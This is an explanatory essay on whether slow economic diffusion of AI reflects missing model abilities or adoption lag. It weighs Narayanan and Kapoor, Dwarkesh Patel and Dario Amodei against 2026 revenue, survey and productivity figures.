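# Does slow AI diffusion lengthen timelines to transformative AI, or only delay its impact?

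## What diffusion is and why slow diffusion can be read two ways

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, in number of users and in depth of use. It tends to be slow. Factories took decades to make good use of electric motors, and offices took years to get much out of computers. Since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, economists have been asking how fast generative AI will spread. AI forecasters also ask whether its spread so far is evidence of how close we are to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. AI systems do far better on tests than their effect on the economy would suggest. Either the systems are worse at real work than their test scores indicate, or the economy is slow to use them, and the two explanations lead to quite different forecasts for the next ten years.

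At the end of 2026, the gap between what AI can do and its measured effect on the economy is wide. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November the company's mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with its model Claude. The next day the maintainers of Lean, the proof-checking language Alpöge used, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). In software, the evaluation group METR published its findings that week in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Meanwhile, US output per hour rose at about its long-run average rate over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1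 percent*.

### From a new model to measured output

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, divides the path from a new model to its economic effect into invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. Invention is a new method or model. They use "innovation" to mean a product that people can use. Adoption is when a person or firm decides to start using it, and diffusion covers the later changes in organisations, laws and habits. The table calls this last stage "deep use" and keeps "diffusion" for the spread as a whole. The table also adds a final step, measured output, because a change in how people work takes time to show up in the statistics. Its example is a legal research tool, which a reviewer in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, used to explain the same stages.

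| Step | In the legal example | Usual measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | A lab trains a better language model | Benchmarks |
| Product | A company builds a research tool on the model | Uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the tool |
| First adoption | A law firm buys licences and some lawyers try the tool | Surveys of who uses AI |
| Deep use | The firm changes who drafts, who checks and what it charges | Hours of use, share of tasks |
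| Measured output | Lawyers get more work done per hour | Productivity statistics |

The measures mostly follow Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the essay. Each covers one step and gives little information about the next.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Capability is broader and covers what a model can do with a good set-up and the information it needs. A benchmark score can understate capability if the set-up is poor, or overstate it if the test leaves out the hard part of a job. Narayanan's example of overstatement is the bar exam, which an AI can pass even though, in the slides' words, "Lawyers' job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day."

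Firms seem to adopt AI more easily than they put it to use. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia early in the year. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, or under 4% of a 40-hour week. Programmers at the same firms may well use it far more, so this average is not an estimate for the whole workforce. Nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Those figures come from a study cited in a paper by Narayanan and Kapoor, as quoted in Second Thoughts' blog essay *Lab vs. Life*. In November 2026, executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change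 agents*, that most companies had paid for access to AI tools but had not yet worked out what to do next.

Economists would use the term "adoption friction" for any cost or delay on the user's side, such as procurement, retraining or regulation, that comes between having the licence and changing the work.

Productivity gains can also take time to show up in the statistics. Productivity is output divided by hours worked, and the hours a firm spends learning a tool and reorganizing its work count even if output hasn't yet risen. So measured productivity can dip before it rises. A Goldman Sachs analysis of the personal computer, reported by Fortune (2026), found this sort of J-shaped path. Counting from 1981, the PC was a modest drag on productivity for the first four years, produced no statistically significant gain until after the eighth, and had a peak effect of roughly 0.6 percentage points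 in year 12. If AI kept to the same schedule from ChatGPT's launch, the gains would become visible around 2030 and peak around 2034. This is only one precedent, and a bad guide if AI turns out to be easier to install than a PC, but it shows that flat productivity figures four years in are compatible with a large effect later.

The share of potential users who have adopted a technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. Adoption is slow at first, when few people have seen the technology work. It speeds up once there are enough users for others to copy, and slows again when most of the remaining non-users have little use for it. In the simplest mathematical model, the number of new users each year is proportional to the share of potential users who already use the technology multiplied by the share who do not. Adoption is therefore slow at both ends of the curve and fastest when half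 of potential users have adopted.

The bottom of an S-curve looks much the same whether adoption will level off at 90% of firms or at 15%. AI also has at least two such curves, one for access and one for hours of use. The firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed are well up the first and still low on the second, so people can use correct numbers to describe AI adoption as either very fast or very slow.

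Economists at the Federal Reserve think AI is probably a general-purpose technology, one of a small class of inventions that often start slowly. People use these technologies across most of the economy, and the technologies keep improving and lead to further inventions. Steam and electricity are the standard examples. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, argue that AI appears to have all three traits and will likely have large and persistent effects on productivity. They judge the effect on aggregate productivity to be small so far, with most firms using AI lightly or not at all, though they did most of their analysis in June. The information sector, which includes software, is further along. Its productivity has grown much faster than the whole economy's since generative AI arrived, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven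 productivity growth in the information sector* (2026).

### The shortfall view and the lag view

On the shortfall view, slow diffusion is mainly evidence that models lack abilities that real work requires. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls the appeal to diffusion lag "cope". He argues that workers do many tasks each day that require judgment and knowledge of their particular company, and that these tasks vary from person to person and from day to day. People learn them on the job. Models, he argues, have no robust way of doing so, and developers cannot train them in advance for every small task in every workplace. If he is right, we should expect high scores alongside low use, with models becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predict but more useful only as fast as the pessimists do.

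Dwarkesh wrote before the mathematical results of 2026, but those do not obviously weaken his argument, since a computer can check a proof but cannot check most office work. Two pieces of evidence from November 2026 fit the argument fairly well. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared the length of task that models complete 80% of the time in real work at OpenAI and Google with the length that benchmark trends imply. The benchmark-based figure was 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Both companies have many people who know how to use AI, so reluctant users are unlikely to explain the gap.

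On the lag view, slow diffusion mainly shows how long people and institutions take to use abilities that AI already has. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses the term "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. At a conference that Semafor covered in *AI's challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, attributed the problem to users, who give the models tasks that are too small, like a web search, or too big, like a billion-dollar problem. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this view because it sells the models, but the view does not depend on OpenAI's claims. For example, a law firm that has billed by the hour for a century, with partners who are liable for every filing, would take years to reorganise around even a flawless research tool.

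Most people hold some mixture of the two views, which is why both definitions say "mainly". For example, readers often associate Narayanan and Kapoor with slow adoption, because the two expect the economic effects to take decades and see limits on the speed of every stage of the chain. But they also think that benchmarks overstate what models can do in professional work, which is a claim about ability.

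### What low use leaves open

Both views are hard to test because nobody directly observes ability at real work or friction separately, only that use is low. Suppose a firm adopts a model when the gain it expects, *G*, is larger than the cost of adopting it, *F*. If the firm doesn't adopt the model, an outsider learns only that *G* is no larger than *F*. The model may be weak, or it may be strong but the firm is very hard to change.

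In a European Central Bank survey from June 2026, about 56% of euro-area workers who used AI said they completed more work, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains*. Those who reported no increase most often blamed the extra time they spent on review. That answer fits both the shortfall view, in which people check the output because it is often wrong, and the lag view, in which they check it because their rules and habits still date from when it was often wrong.

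The same goes for OpenAI's overhang, the gap between what models can do and what people do with them. The analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), read talk of this gap as a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks "clear product-market fit". His reading blames the product, which arguments about models and users tend to overlook.

It helps to write the thing down as a sum:

*date of impact = date of sufficient ability + adoption delay*

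The date of sufficient ability is when some model, with a good set-up and the information it needs, could first do the work that the impact depends on. The adoption delay is all the time between that date and the impact, including the time it takes to build a decent product, so Evans's complaint is about the adoption delay.

Suppose that AI visibly transforms the economy in 2038. It could have become capable enough in 2028 and taken ten years to be adopted, or become capable enough in 2036 and taken two. In 2032, an observer with only economic statistics could have a hard time telling these cases apart, even though models that could do the work would have existed for four years in the first case and would still be four years away in the second.

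The sum also explains why people draw opposite conclusions from the same disappointing news. Someone who moves their forecast for impact from 2033 to 2038 has to add five years to the ability date or the delay. People who trust the test results will add them to the delay, while people who think firms quickly hire good workers, whether human or AI, will add them to the ability date. Neither view is unreasonable, and more news of the same kind will not settle which is right.

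The formula's two terms may not be independent. Dwarkesh expects a truly humanlike AI to be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee, since it could read the company's files in minutes. If so, greater ability would shorten the delay, and a ten-year wait after 2028 would be hard to believe.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

So far, the question has been whether today's low use of AI is *evidence* that should lower estimates of what current models can do.

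Whether slow diffusion also slows AI progress is a separate question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in many fields developers can improve AI only by learning from real use, so slow adoption holds back the next round of models. *Lab vs. Life* illustrates this with Waymo's self-driving cars, which have been in development for about twenty years because each stage needed road trials. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed three hours to surpass the best humans. If most valuable work is like driving, slow diffusion pushes back the ability date even when it is no sign of a shortfall today, but it may not do so if the work that matters is more like chess.

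Forecasts also differ in whether they predict when AI will gain an ability or when it will have an impact. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" some time in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which an AI company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the best human team in the world and no AI. This is an ability date, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor give an impact date when they write that transformative economic and social effects will take decades. Both forecasts could be right about timing, though the two camps disagree about much else, including whether superintelligence is a coherent idea.

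Forecasters may also be better at predicting when AI will gain new capabilities than when it will affect society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor credit Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, with "eerily accurate" predictions in 2021 about the technology, but they think much less of his predictions about its effects on society.

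## The argument that profitable AI abilities would already be in wide use

Firms might turn AI down because the models are weak or because adoption costs are high. Dwarkesh argues that the costs can't be very high, because firms hire people all the time, and hiring is a lot of trouble. An AI that could do a person's job would be less trouble to take on. He concludes that if firms are not buying AI labour on an enormous scale, the AI on sale can't do the jobs.

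This is an argument from revealed preference, which infers what something is worth from what people choose to buy or use. It is appealing because buyers risk their own money. Developers can train a model to do well on a test, but they can't easily get thousands of companies to keep paying for something useless. For much the same reason, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" and the hardest one to game.

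### From hiring to missing ability

Dwarkesh's essay of December 2025 is informal, but the argument in it comes apart into steps:

1. Firms hire people constantly, although hiring is slow, costly and risky.
2. An AI with the abilities of a human knowledge worker would be easier to take on than a person.
3. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would pay trillions for AI that could do the same work.
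4. Firms actually pay AI companies a tiny fraction of that.
5. So current models lack abilities that the work requires.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Dwarkesh points out that an AI could read a company's files quickly, and that employers would face less risk of a bad hire. He compares hiring to what economists call a "lemons market", such as the market for used cars, where buyers hesitate to buy anything because they can't tell good from bad before they pay. An employer needs some months to learn whether a new hire is good, and a mistake is expensive. With AI, the employer could check one copy of a model and then start as many more as it liked, all with the same abilities. The copies could also share what they learned.

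Dwarkesh takes another comparison from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who likens artificial general intelligence (AGI) to skilled, experienced and enterprising immigrants. People who expect AI to spread slowly usually compare it to earlier technologies. Such immigrants join an economy right away, without anyone redesigning its offices for them, because they work out where they are needed and learn the rest. Byrnes argues that AGI could do the same. Dwarkesh uses the term to mean roughly an AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

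The history of electric motors suggests that AI adoption could take decades, while the experience of skilled immigrants suggests it could take months. But the immigrant comparison applies only to an AI that can work out for itself how a workplace operates. Dwarkesh thinks it doesn't fit current models, mainly because they lack continual learning, or learning on the job. He makes an exception for coding, where he grants that AI was already providing a lot of value.

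### The firm's choice in numbers

The gain that a firm weighs against *F*, its one-off cost of integration, is a saving of *S* dollars a year multiplied by *T* years of use, so

*net gain = S × T − F*

The saving is what is left after paying for the AI itself, and the formula ignores interest.

An imaginary insurer has 50 claims handlers who cost it $4 million a year in total. An AI that could do the whole job would cost $0.5 million a year to run, so *S* is $3.5 million. The insurer expects to use the AI for three years, and integration costs $5 million for new software, security checks, lawyers and severance pay. The net gain is 3.5 × 3 − 5, or $5.5 million. The insurer would be right to refuse the AI only if integration cost more than $10.5 million, which is over two and a half years of the whole team's pay. No firm spends that much on bringing in new staff, so Dwarkesh's argument works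 very well in this case.

Now suppose the AI can handle only 40% of the work, and checking its output takes half of the time saved. The insurer saves 20% of its payroll, or $0.8 million a year, and pays $0.3 million for the AI. Over three years it gains $1.5 million, far less than the $5 million cost of integration, so it sensibly declines. An observer who saw only the refusal might conclude that the model is worthless, even though it can do 40% of the work.

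An intermediate case is a problem for the idea that firms would already be using any profitable ability. Suppose the AI saves the insurer $2 million a year, so that starting now brings a net gain of $1 million. If the insurer expects a ready-made version next year that cuts the integration cost to $2 million, it can wait, use the AI for the remaining two years and gain $2 million. So it waits, even though the AI would pay for itself today. The faster AI products improve, the more often firms will find themselves in this position. The insurer wouldn't wait for the AI that does the whole job, because a year's delay would lose it $3.5 million in savings to avoid $3 million in integration costs.

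### How well the premises hold up

The comparison with skilled immigrants is imperfect because employers have long had procedures for taking on human workers, including contracts, managers, logins and insurance. Even with that advantage, a skilled immigrant can be kept from working. A surgeon who moves to another country often has to requalify before operating there, and her lack of work in the meantime doesn't show that she lacks ability. A very able AI could presumably reduce some of the friction by writing its own software connections and filling in its own compliance forms, but it could not grant itself a licence.

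The point about bad hires is also too broad. It holds for a model that stays the same, but according to Todd, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and its more powerful Mythos model two months after that. A firm that wants the best model has to keep repeating its checks. If it misses a fault, every copy of the model will have it, whereas a bad human hire's mistakes are confined to one job.

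Step 3 moves from what work is worth to what firms would pay an AI company for it, which can be very different. Todd expects the price of AI to be below its value, if anything, because of fierce competition from open-source models. In his coding example, an hour-long task that would cost $30 if a person did it can cost $0.30 with Anthropic's tools, so revenue figures would count only $0.30 for $30 of work.

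If every dollar of AI revenue replaced a hundred dollars of labour in this way, the roughly $120 billion a year that Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in by late 2026 would represent $12 trillion of work a year. That can't be right, because an effect of that size would be obvious in the productivity statistics, and US productivity was growing at about its usual rate. A lot of AI use must go to failed attempts, output that people have to fix, and things that nobody would have paid a person to do. Still, the example is a good reason not to treat AI's share of spending as its share of work.

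Competition does not seem to be pushing prices down to cost, at least at the top of the market. Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* (online by late July 2026), estimates that Anthropic's profit margin rose from 40% in 2025 to probably more than 80% on running its Fable model. At a margin of 80%, customers pay five times what it costs to run the model. That price could still be a small part of what the work is worth to them, so the high margin doesn't refute the objection, but the objection now depends on the gap between price and value.

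The same essay gives an estimate based on chip rents, which avoids the problem of competition between labs. Dwarkesh reckons that if a human-level software engineer could run on a single H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, the chip should rent for over $250,000 a year, which was about 15 times the going rate for renting one at short notice. Chips are scarce and manufacturers can't quickly make many more, so companies would bid against each other for them, and rents would climb towards an engineer's salary even if the labs competed away all their own profits. Rents did climb by more than 40% from a low point in February, and Google is reportedly paying SpaceX about twice the short-notice price for a large block of newer chips. But even if the H100's rent doubled too, Dwarkesh's figure would still be seven or eight times higher. This seems like better evidence than revenue that human-level AI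 engineers weren't on sale in the summer of 2026, although it assumes that millions of extra engineers wouldn't drive down the going salary.

A bigger weakness is that revenue is a poor guide to how much ability AI still lacks, because most jobs mix tasks it can do with tasks it can't. Dwarkesh himself thinks that no fixed set of skills is enough to automate even one job. In the insurer's case, automating all of the work instead of 40% raised the yearly saving from $0.5 million to $3.5 million, and much of that increase would come from the last few tasks, when the insurer no longer needs a person at the desk. Spending on AI could therefore stay low for years while models improved, and then rise suddenly. Dwarkesh expects something similar, because he thinks much of the value in knowledge work comes from the very best people. A model at the level of the median worker would then earn less than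 we would expect, and one that matched the best could have an "explosive" effect.

Someone also has to build the product. Programmers get far more out of models through coding agents, which can read a whole project and run the code, than they would by pasting questions into a chat window. If nobody had built those agents, revenue from programmers would be much lower, and by the same reasoning we would conclude that the models couldn't code. Accountants and insurers may well still lack an equivalent product.

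The argument gives good reason to think that no company was selling an AI that could fully replace a typical knowledge worker, which is a narrower conclusion than the one Dwarkesh draws. It doesn't show which abilities short of full replacement exist, or how many years away the rest are.

### Amodei's reply

In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Dwarkesh Patel told Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that he thinks diffusion is "cope".

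Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code, his company's coding agent. It is very easy to set up, and in principle a developer at a large company could start using it as quickly as one at a start-up. In practice, he said, start-ups adopt such products many months before a large company that sells food. The large company's lawyers have to review the product, and then its security and compliance staff do. Its leaders have to be convinced that spending, say, $50 million makes sense, and then explain to the people two levels below them how 3,000 developers will get it.

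This is a good argument because it holds the model fixed. Both companies can buy the same Claude Code on the same day, so if one starts months later, the delay is hard to attribute to the model. But the tool may be worse at a food distributor's work than at a start-up's, because a start-up writes mostly new code, while the distributor may have thirty years of old code that a model handles less well. Amodei, whose company sells the product, also gave no figures for the delay beyond "many months".

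Even if we accept the example completely, it explains a delay of months, and Amodei did not claim more than that. He described one fast exponential curve for what models can do and another, following behind it, for their spread through the economy. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly, because someone has to change security permissions and rewrite the old software the new tool must work with. Dwarkesh was willing to accept "a slight slowdown" of this kind, but he objected to the claim that we basically have AGI already and that only slow diffusion hides it.

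The two men agree on that point. Amodei has strong commercial reasons to say that we are basically at AGI, but he said he did not believe we were. He expects a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a very large number of AI systems that match or exceed the best human experts. If it existed, he said, "we would know it", and so would everyone in Washington. His view is close to the narrower conclusion above.

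Amodei and Dwarkesh differ over what happens once such AI exists. Amodei said it would take one or two years to bring in trillions of dollars in revenue, and that he could stretch this to five, though he was sceptical of that. Dwarkesh's argument about hiring implies that a five-year wait is unlikely. They also disagree about how much learning on the job matters. Amodei thinks existing methods, with longer inputs for the models to read, may be enough to bring in trillions, while Dwarkesh doubts that AI will change the world very much without such learning.

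Dwarkesh then applied the revealed-preference argument to Amodei himself, asking why Anthropic wasn't buying all the computing power it could get if it really expected a country of geniuses within a few years. Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure about the timing of revenue. He said a company that bought $1 trillion of computing power for a year in which it earned $800 billion would go bankrupt. His caution fits a sincere belief in a lag, but it would also fit some private doubt about the models.

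### What AI companies earned in 2026

Anthropic's revenue grew sharply in the year after Dwarkesh's essay. Its run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was $9 billion to $10 billion at the end of 2025, according to Amodei. By 31 October 2026 it was about $81 billion, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, as reported in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

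A growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times a month's subscription revenue. Ordinary accounting gives lower figures that also show rapid growth. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). It reached $33.2 billion over nine months, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). That implies third-quarter revenue of $16.9 billion, or about $68 billion annualized.

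OpenAI grew more slowly. Its revenue doubled from $20 billion at the end of 2025 to a run rate of $40 billion in August, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's revenue run rate tops $65 billion ahead of expected IPO*. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) cautions that the two companies may measure revenue differently, so adding their figures gives only a rough total.

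Dwarkesh wrote in December 2025 that the labs' revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off", meaning a factor of 10,000. For the wages, we can use his estimate from the February interview that the world pays human workers $50 trillion a year.

| | End of 2025 | Latest figure in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic run rate | $9–10 billion | $81 billion (October) |
| OpenAI run rate | $20 billion | $40 billion (August) |
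| Both together | about $30 billion | about $121 billion |
| Share of $50 trillion in wages | 0.06% | 0.24% |
| Orders of magnitude below wages | 3.2 | 2.6 |

Four orders of magnitude was an overstatement even at the time. It would have meant revenue of $5 billion, a sixth of what the two companies were taking in. Comparing Anthropic alone with all the world's wages gives a gap of 3.7 orders of magnitude, which rounds up to four. The $50 trillion figure for wages is a round number that Dwarkesh mentioned in conversation, but halving it would lower each gap by only 0.3 orders of magnitude. He also counted only knowledge workers in the essay, which makes the true gap even smaller.

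None of this makes it plausible that human-level AI workers were already on the market. About a quarter of one percent of wages is very little, and the figure rises to only 2.4% if the value of AI is, say, ten times its price.

The growth in revenue is more interesting than its level. In his essay, Dwarkesh expected models to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, after significant progress on continual learning. The two companies had passed $100 billion before the end of 2026. Amodei's forecast was more accurate. He told Dwarkesh that Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, and guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. Tenfold growth would have taken the company to between $61 billion and $68 billion by the end of October, and its revenue was higher than that.

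People who expect AI to take decades to spread see slow procurement at large companies as the main obstacle, which makes recent sales harder for them to explain. According to Ehsan, the number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months. They could reply that paying for AI is different from reorganising work around it, and the surveys of executives mostly support them. But firms do seem able to buy quickly when they want to.

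That supports Dwarkesh's first two steps, since it suggests that friction isn't enough to hold back a product people find useful. It also makes his conclusion less comforting for anyone who hopes for long timelines. If revenue was low in 2025 because AI lacked the necessary abilities, an eightfold rise in ten months suggests that developers were adding them quickly. If slow adoption was the cause, the lag was short, at least among the customers who were buying. Anyone who moved their forecast later because of the low revenue should have moved it earlier again after the rise.

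Dwarkesh seems to have changed his numbers but not his explanation of them. In his essay on computing prices, he expected Anthropic to end 2026 at $100 billion to $150 billion and worked through what would have to happen for it to reach $1 trillion a year later. He saw no deep reason for the trend to continue and wrote that it was "ultimately a question about AI capabilities". If October's 14% growth repeats in November and December, the company will end the year at about $105 billion, near the bottom of his range.

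Growth was uneven over the year, however. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion at the start of January to $19 billion at the end of February and then to $30 billion, according to *AI 163 Mythos Quest*. Axios put it at $65 billion at the end of July, a sevenfold rise in seven months. Over the next three months it rose by only a quarter, which is equivalent to growing about 2.4 times in a year. Summer holidays may have contributed to the slowdown, since Anthropic notes in its filing that holidays affect the figure. A shortage of chips may have contributed too. Todd had predicted in the spring that the company couldn't keep up its early pace because there wasn't enough computing power to sell. If supply is limiting sales, revenue no longer measures demand.

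Anthropic warns in the filing that its growth will slow, possibly sharply. Before the listing, Reuters reported that the company was projecting revenue of about $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to Free Press Journal. That would be about 0.4% of the world's wages, and Amodei thinks his country of geniuses will more likely than not exist by then. Companies have reasons to show investors a number they are sure to beat. But if the projection is sincere, Anthropic is planning either for a lag of some years or for models that still can't do most people's jobs.

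## What slows adoption when the ability is already there

Even when a model can already do a firm's work, given a good set-up and the right information, the firm still has to buy it, satisfy regulators and insurers, rearrange the work, train its staff, find the data and win people over. If Anthropic is planning for a lag of some years, these tasks could explain it. A better model would shorten some of them far more than others.

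### From purchase to daily use

Amodei said that procurement and security review can take many months at a large company. They can take much longer in critical infrastructure, according to interviews in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026). One interviewee said that a company on five-year planning cycles is "not nimble enough to take advantage of an emerging technology". Another described four-year regulatory cycles, in which a company that doesn't plan an investment early can miss its chance. If a company can add spending only once every five years, and a useful model comes out at a random point in the cycle, the average wait is two and a half years.

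A better model could fill in the security questionnaire, but the company would still have to wait for the next budget round. The model might even lengthen the review, because an agent that can do more usually needs access to more systems. Employees often don't wait for these steps. The same interviews describe "shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without their employer's approval, often on private subscriptions. Light use can therefore start long before the official purchase, though a private account usually can't work inside the company's systems.

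Regulation adds years in some fields and almost nothing in others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that coding assistants became widespread among software developers within one to four years of release. Healthcare AI systems that match human diagnostic accuracy in research often need three to five more years before widespread use. Regulatory approval accounts for only part of that time, which also includes training doctors and fitting the tool into clinics. A better model could speed up the application for approval, but it couldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. Similarly, a more accurate model should lead to fewer liability lawsuits, but courts and insurers still have to settle who pays when it is wrong.

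These rules slow particular tasks more than whole industries. Erik Wexler, who runs Providence, a large US health system, said that AI tools that transcribe appointments save some of its physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day (Brown, 2026, *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*). A transcription tool doesn't diagnose anyone, so a hospital can adopt it much more easily than an AI radiologist.

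Redesigning the work is probably the slowest step for an ordinary firm. Suppose a contract takes ten days to produce, four for drafting and six for approvals. An AI that drafts instantly cuts the total to six days. To cut it further, somebody has to decide that the contract needs fewer approvals. Neil Ashe, who runs the lighting company Acuity, described changing the company as the main difficulty at a panel discussion covered by Stanford University (2025), saying, "The technology is not the hard part".

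Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how long this redesign will take with AI. In the San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?*, the bank's president, Mary Daly, recalls that with electricity, firms had to re-engineer factory floors and retrain workers, which took a long time. A very good AI could draw up a new process in an afternoon, but it would have a harder time getting agreement from managers whose approval the new process no longer required.

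Retraining should take less time, and a better product can make some of it unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, had been out for nearly a year and hardly anyone used them. Their use rose dramatically when GPT-5 introduced a switch that picks the right kind of model automatically, even though users hadn't learned anything new.

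Data slows adoption when it is scattered or was never recorded. Better models help a lot with scattered data, since they can read thousands of badly organised files, but they help less with unwritten knowledge, such as which customer always pays late and which supplier to ring when a part is missing. An AI would have to ask people or watch them work, and then remember what it learned. Human recruits do this in their first few months, so Dwarkesh would count a model's failure to do it as a missing ability. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, also often lack the technical staff to connect a model to their records.

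Evidence on staff resistance is limited. Interviewees in *Making Sense of AI Limitations* (2025) said that people fear unfamiliar technology and that firms scarcely use AI for important decisions, though the latter may just be prudence. The spread of shadow AI suggests that many employees are keener on AI than their employers, at least when it helps them do their jobs. They are likely to feel differently about tools that could replace them. If so, better AI would increase resistance, which could last as long as the affected workers have unions or can vote.

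### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

The best-known argument for a long delay is "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their median outcome is a slow transformation over decades, though they don't attach probabilities to it. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect a very large effect in the end.

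They argue that each of their four stages, from invention to diffusion, has its own speed limit. In a hypothetical case where the stages take one, two, five and twelve years in sequence, AI that made invention ten times faster would cut the total from 20 years to 19.1. In reality the stages overlap, but this example shows why the two authors are fairly relaxed about rapid progress in the labs.

Invention is slow when new knowledge requires experiments on people or organisations, as with drugs or economic policy. Second Thoughts quotes their view that societies probably won't allow a rapid expansion of such experiments, and shouldn't. Product development is slow because of what they call the capability-reliability gap, the difference between doing a task sometimes and doing it dependably enough for people to trust the result. A product also needs a lot of ordinary engineering around the model.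 In their example, a social media site's recommender system can need on the order of a million lines of code besides the machine learning.

Adoption then proceeds as fast as people change their habits and learn what can go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this has sped up, and think that by some measures AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer. Generative AI reached 40% of US adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while the PC reached 20% within three. But the comparison leaves out how many hours people spend on each, and a PC was expensive while a chatbot can be free.

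The last stage, diffusion, worries them most because it often requires many people to act together. They write in their guide that users change slowly but predictably, whereas rigid institutions might not reform at all. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks.

They expect the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. There, they write, the spread of AI "lags decades behind innovation", largely because developers can't foresee every condition in which people will use a complicated model. They cite a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

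The sepsis tool is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't really show a lag between ability and use, because the tool didn't work well enough. Hospitals that waited were right to do so. Much of the delay in dangerous fields is time spent finding out whether the ability exists, so it belongs partly to the shortfall view. Even a model that was reliable from the start would have to go through trials, because its users couldn't know it was reliable without them.

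Narayanan and Kapoor say their forecast doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They wrote in September 2025 that neither disappointment with GPT-5 nor a breakthrough the next day should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. This is consistent, but it means only evidence about how AI is used can count against them. AI revenue growth in 2026 is some evidence of that kind, although it bears much more on adoption than on the reorganisation they expect to take longest.

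*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, objects to the comparison with the PC. It argues that social media, search and smartphones are closer to AI, and that they took off in years. This seems right for access, since most people already own the device they need. It is less convincing for deep use, because social media spread without institutions such as hospitals having to reorganise. The reply also cites Claude Code, which wrote about 90% of its own code, as evidence that models are taking over the engineering that products need. If that continues, the time it takes to develop products will be the first limit on adoption to disappear.

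In the reply, the author mostly concedes the point about diffusion, and thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The author also writes that slow adoption by institutions "tells you about institutions, not about the thing being adopted". If that is right, slow adoption can't be used as evidence that the models are weak.

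### The productivity J-curve

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have a theory that explains J-shaped paths like the one Goldman Sachs found for the PC. A new general-purpose technology pays off only after firms have invested in intangible capital, such as new procedures, trained staff and tidy data. When a firm buys a machine, national accounts count it as investment, which is part of output, but when staff spend six months redesigning how they work, the accounts mostly record their hours and not what they produced. Measured productivity therefore falls below true productivity while firms are investing, then grows faster than true productivity when the investment pays off.

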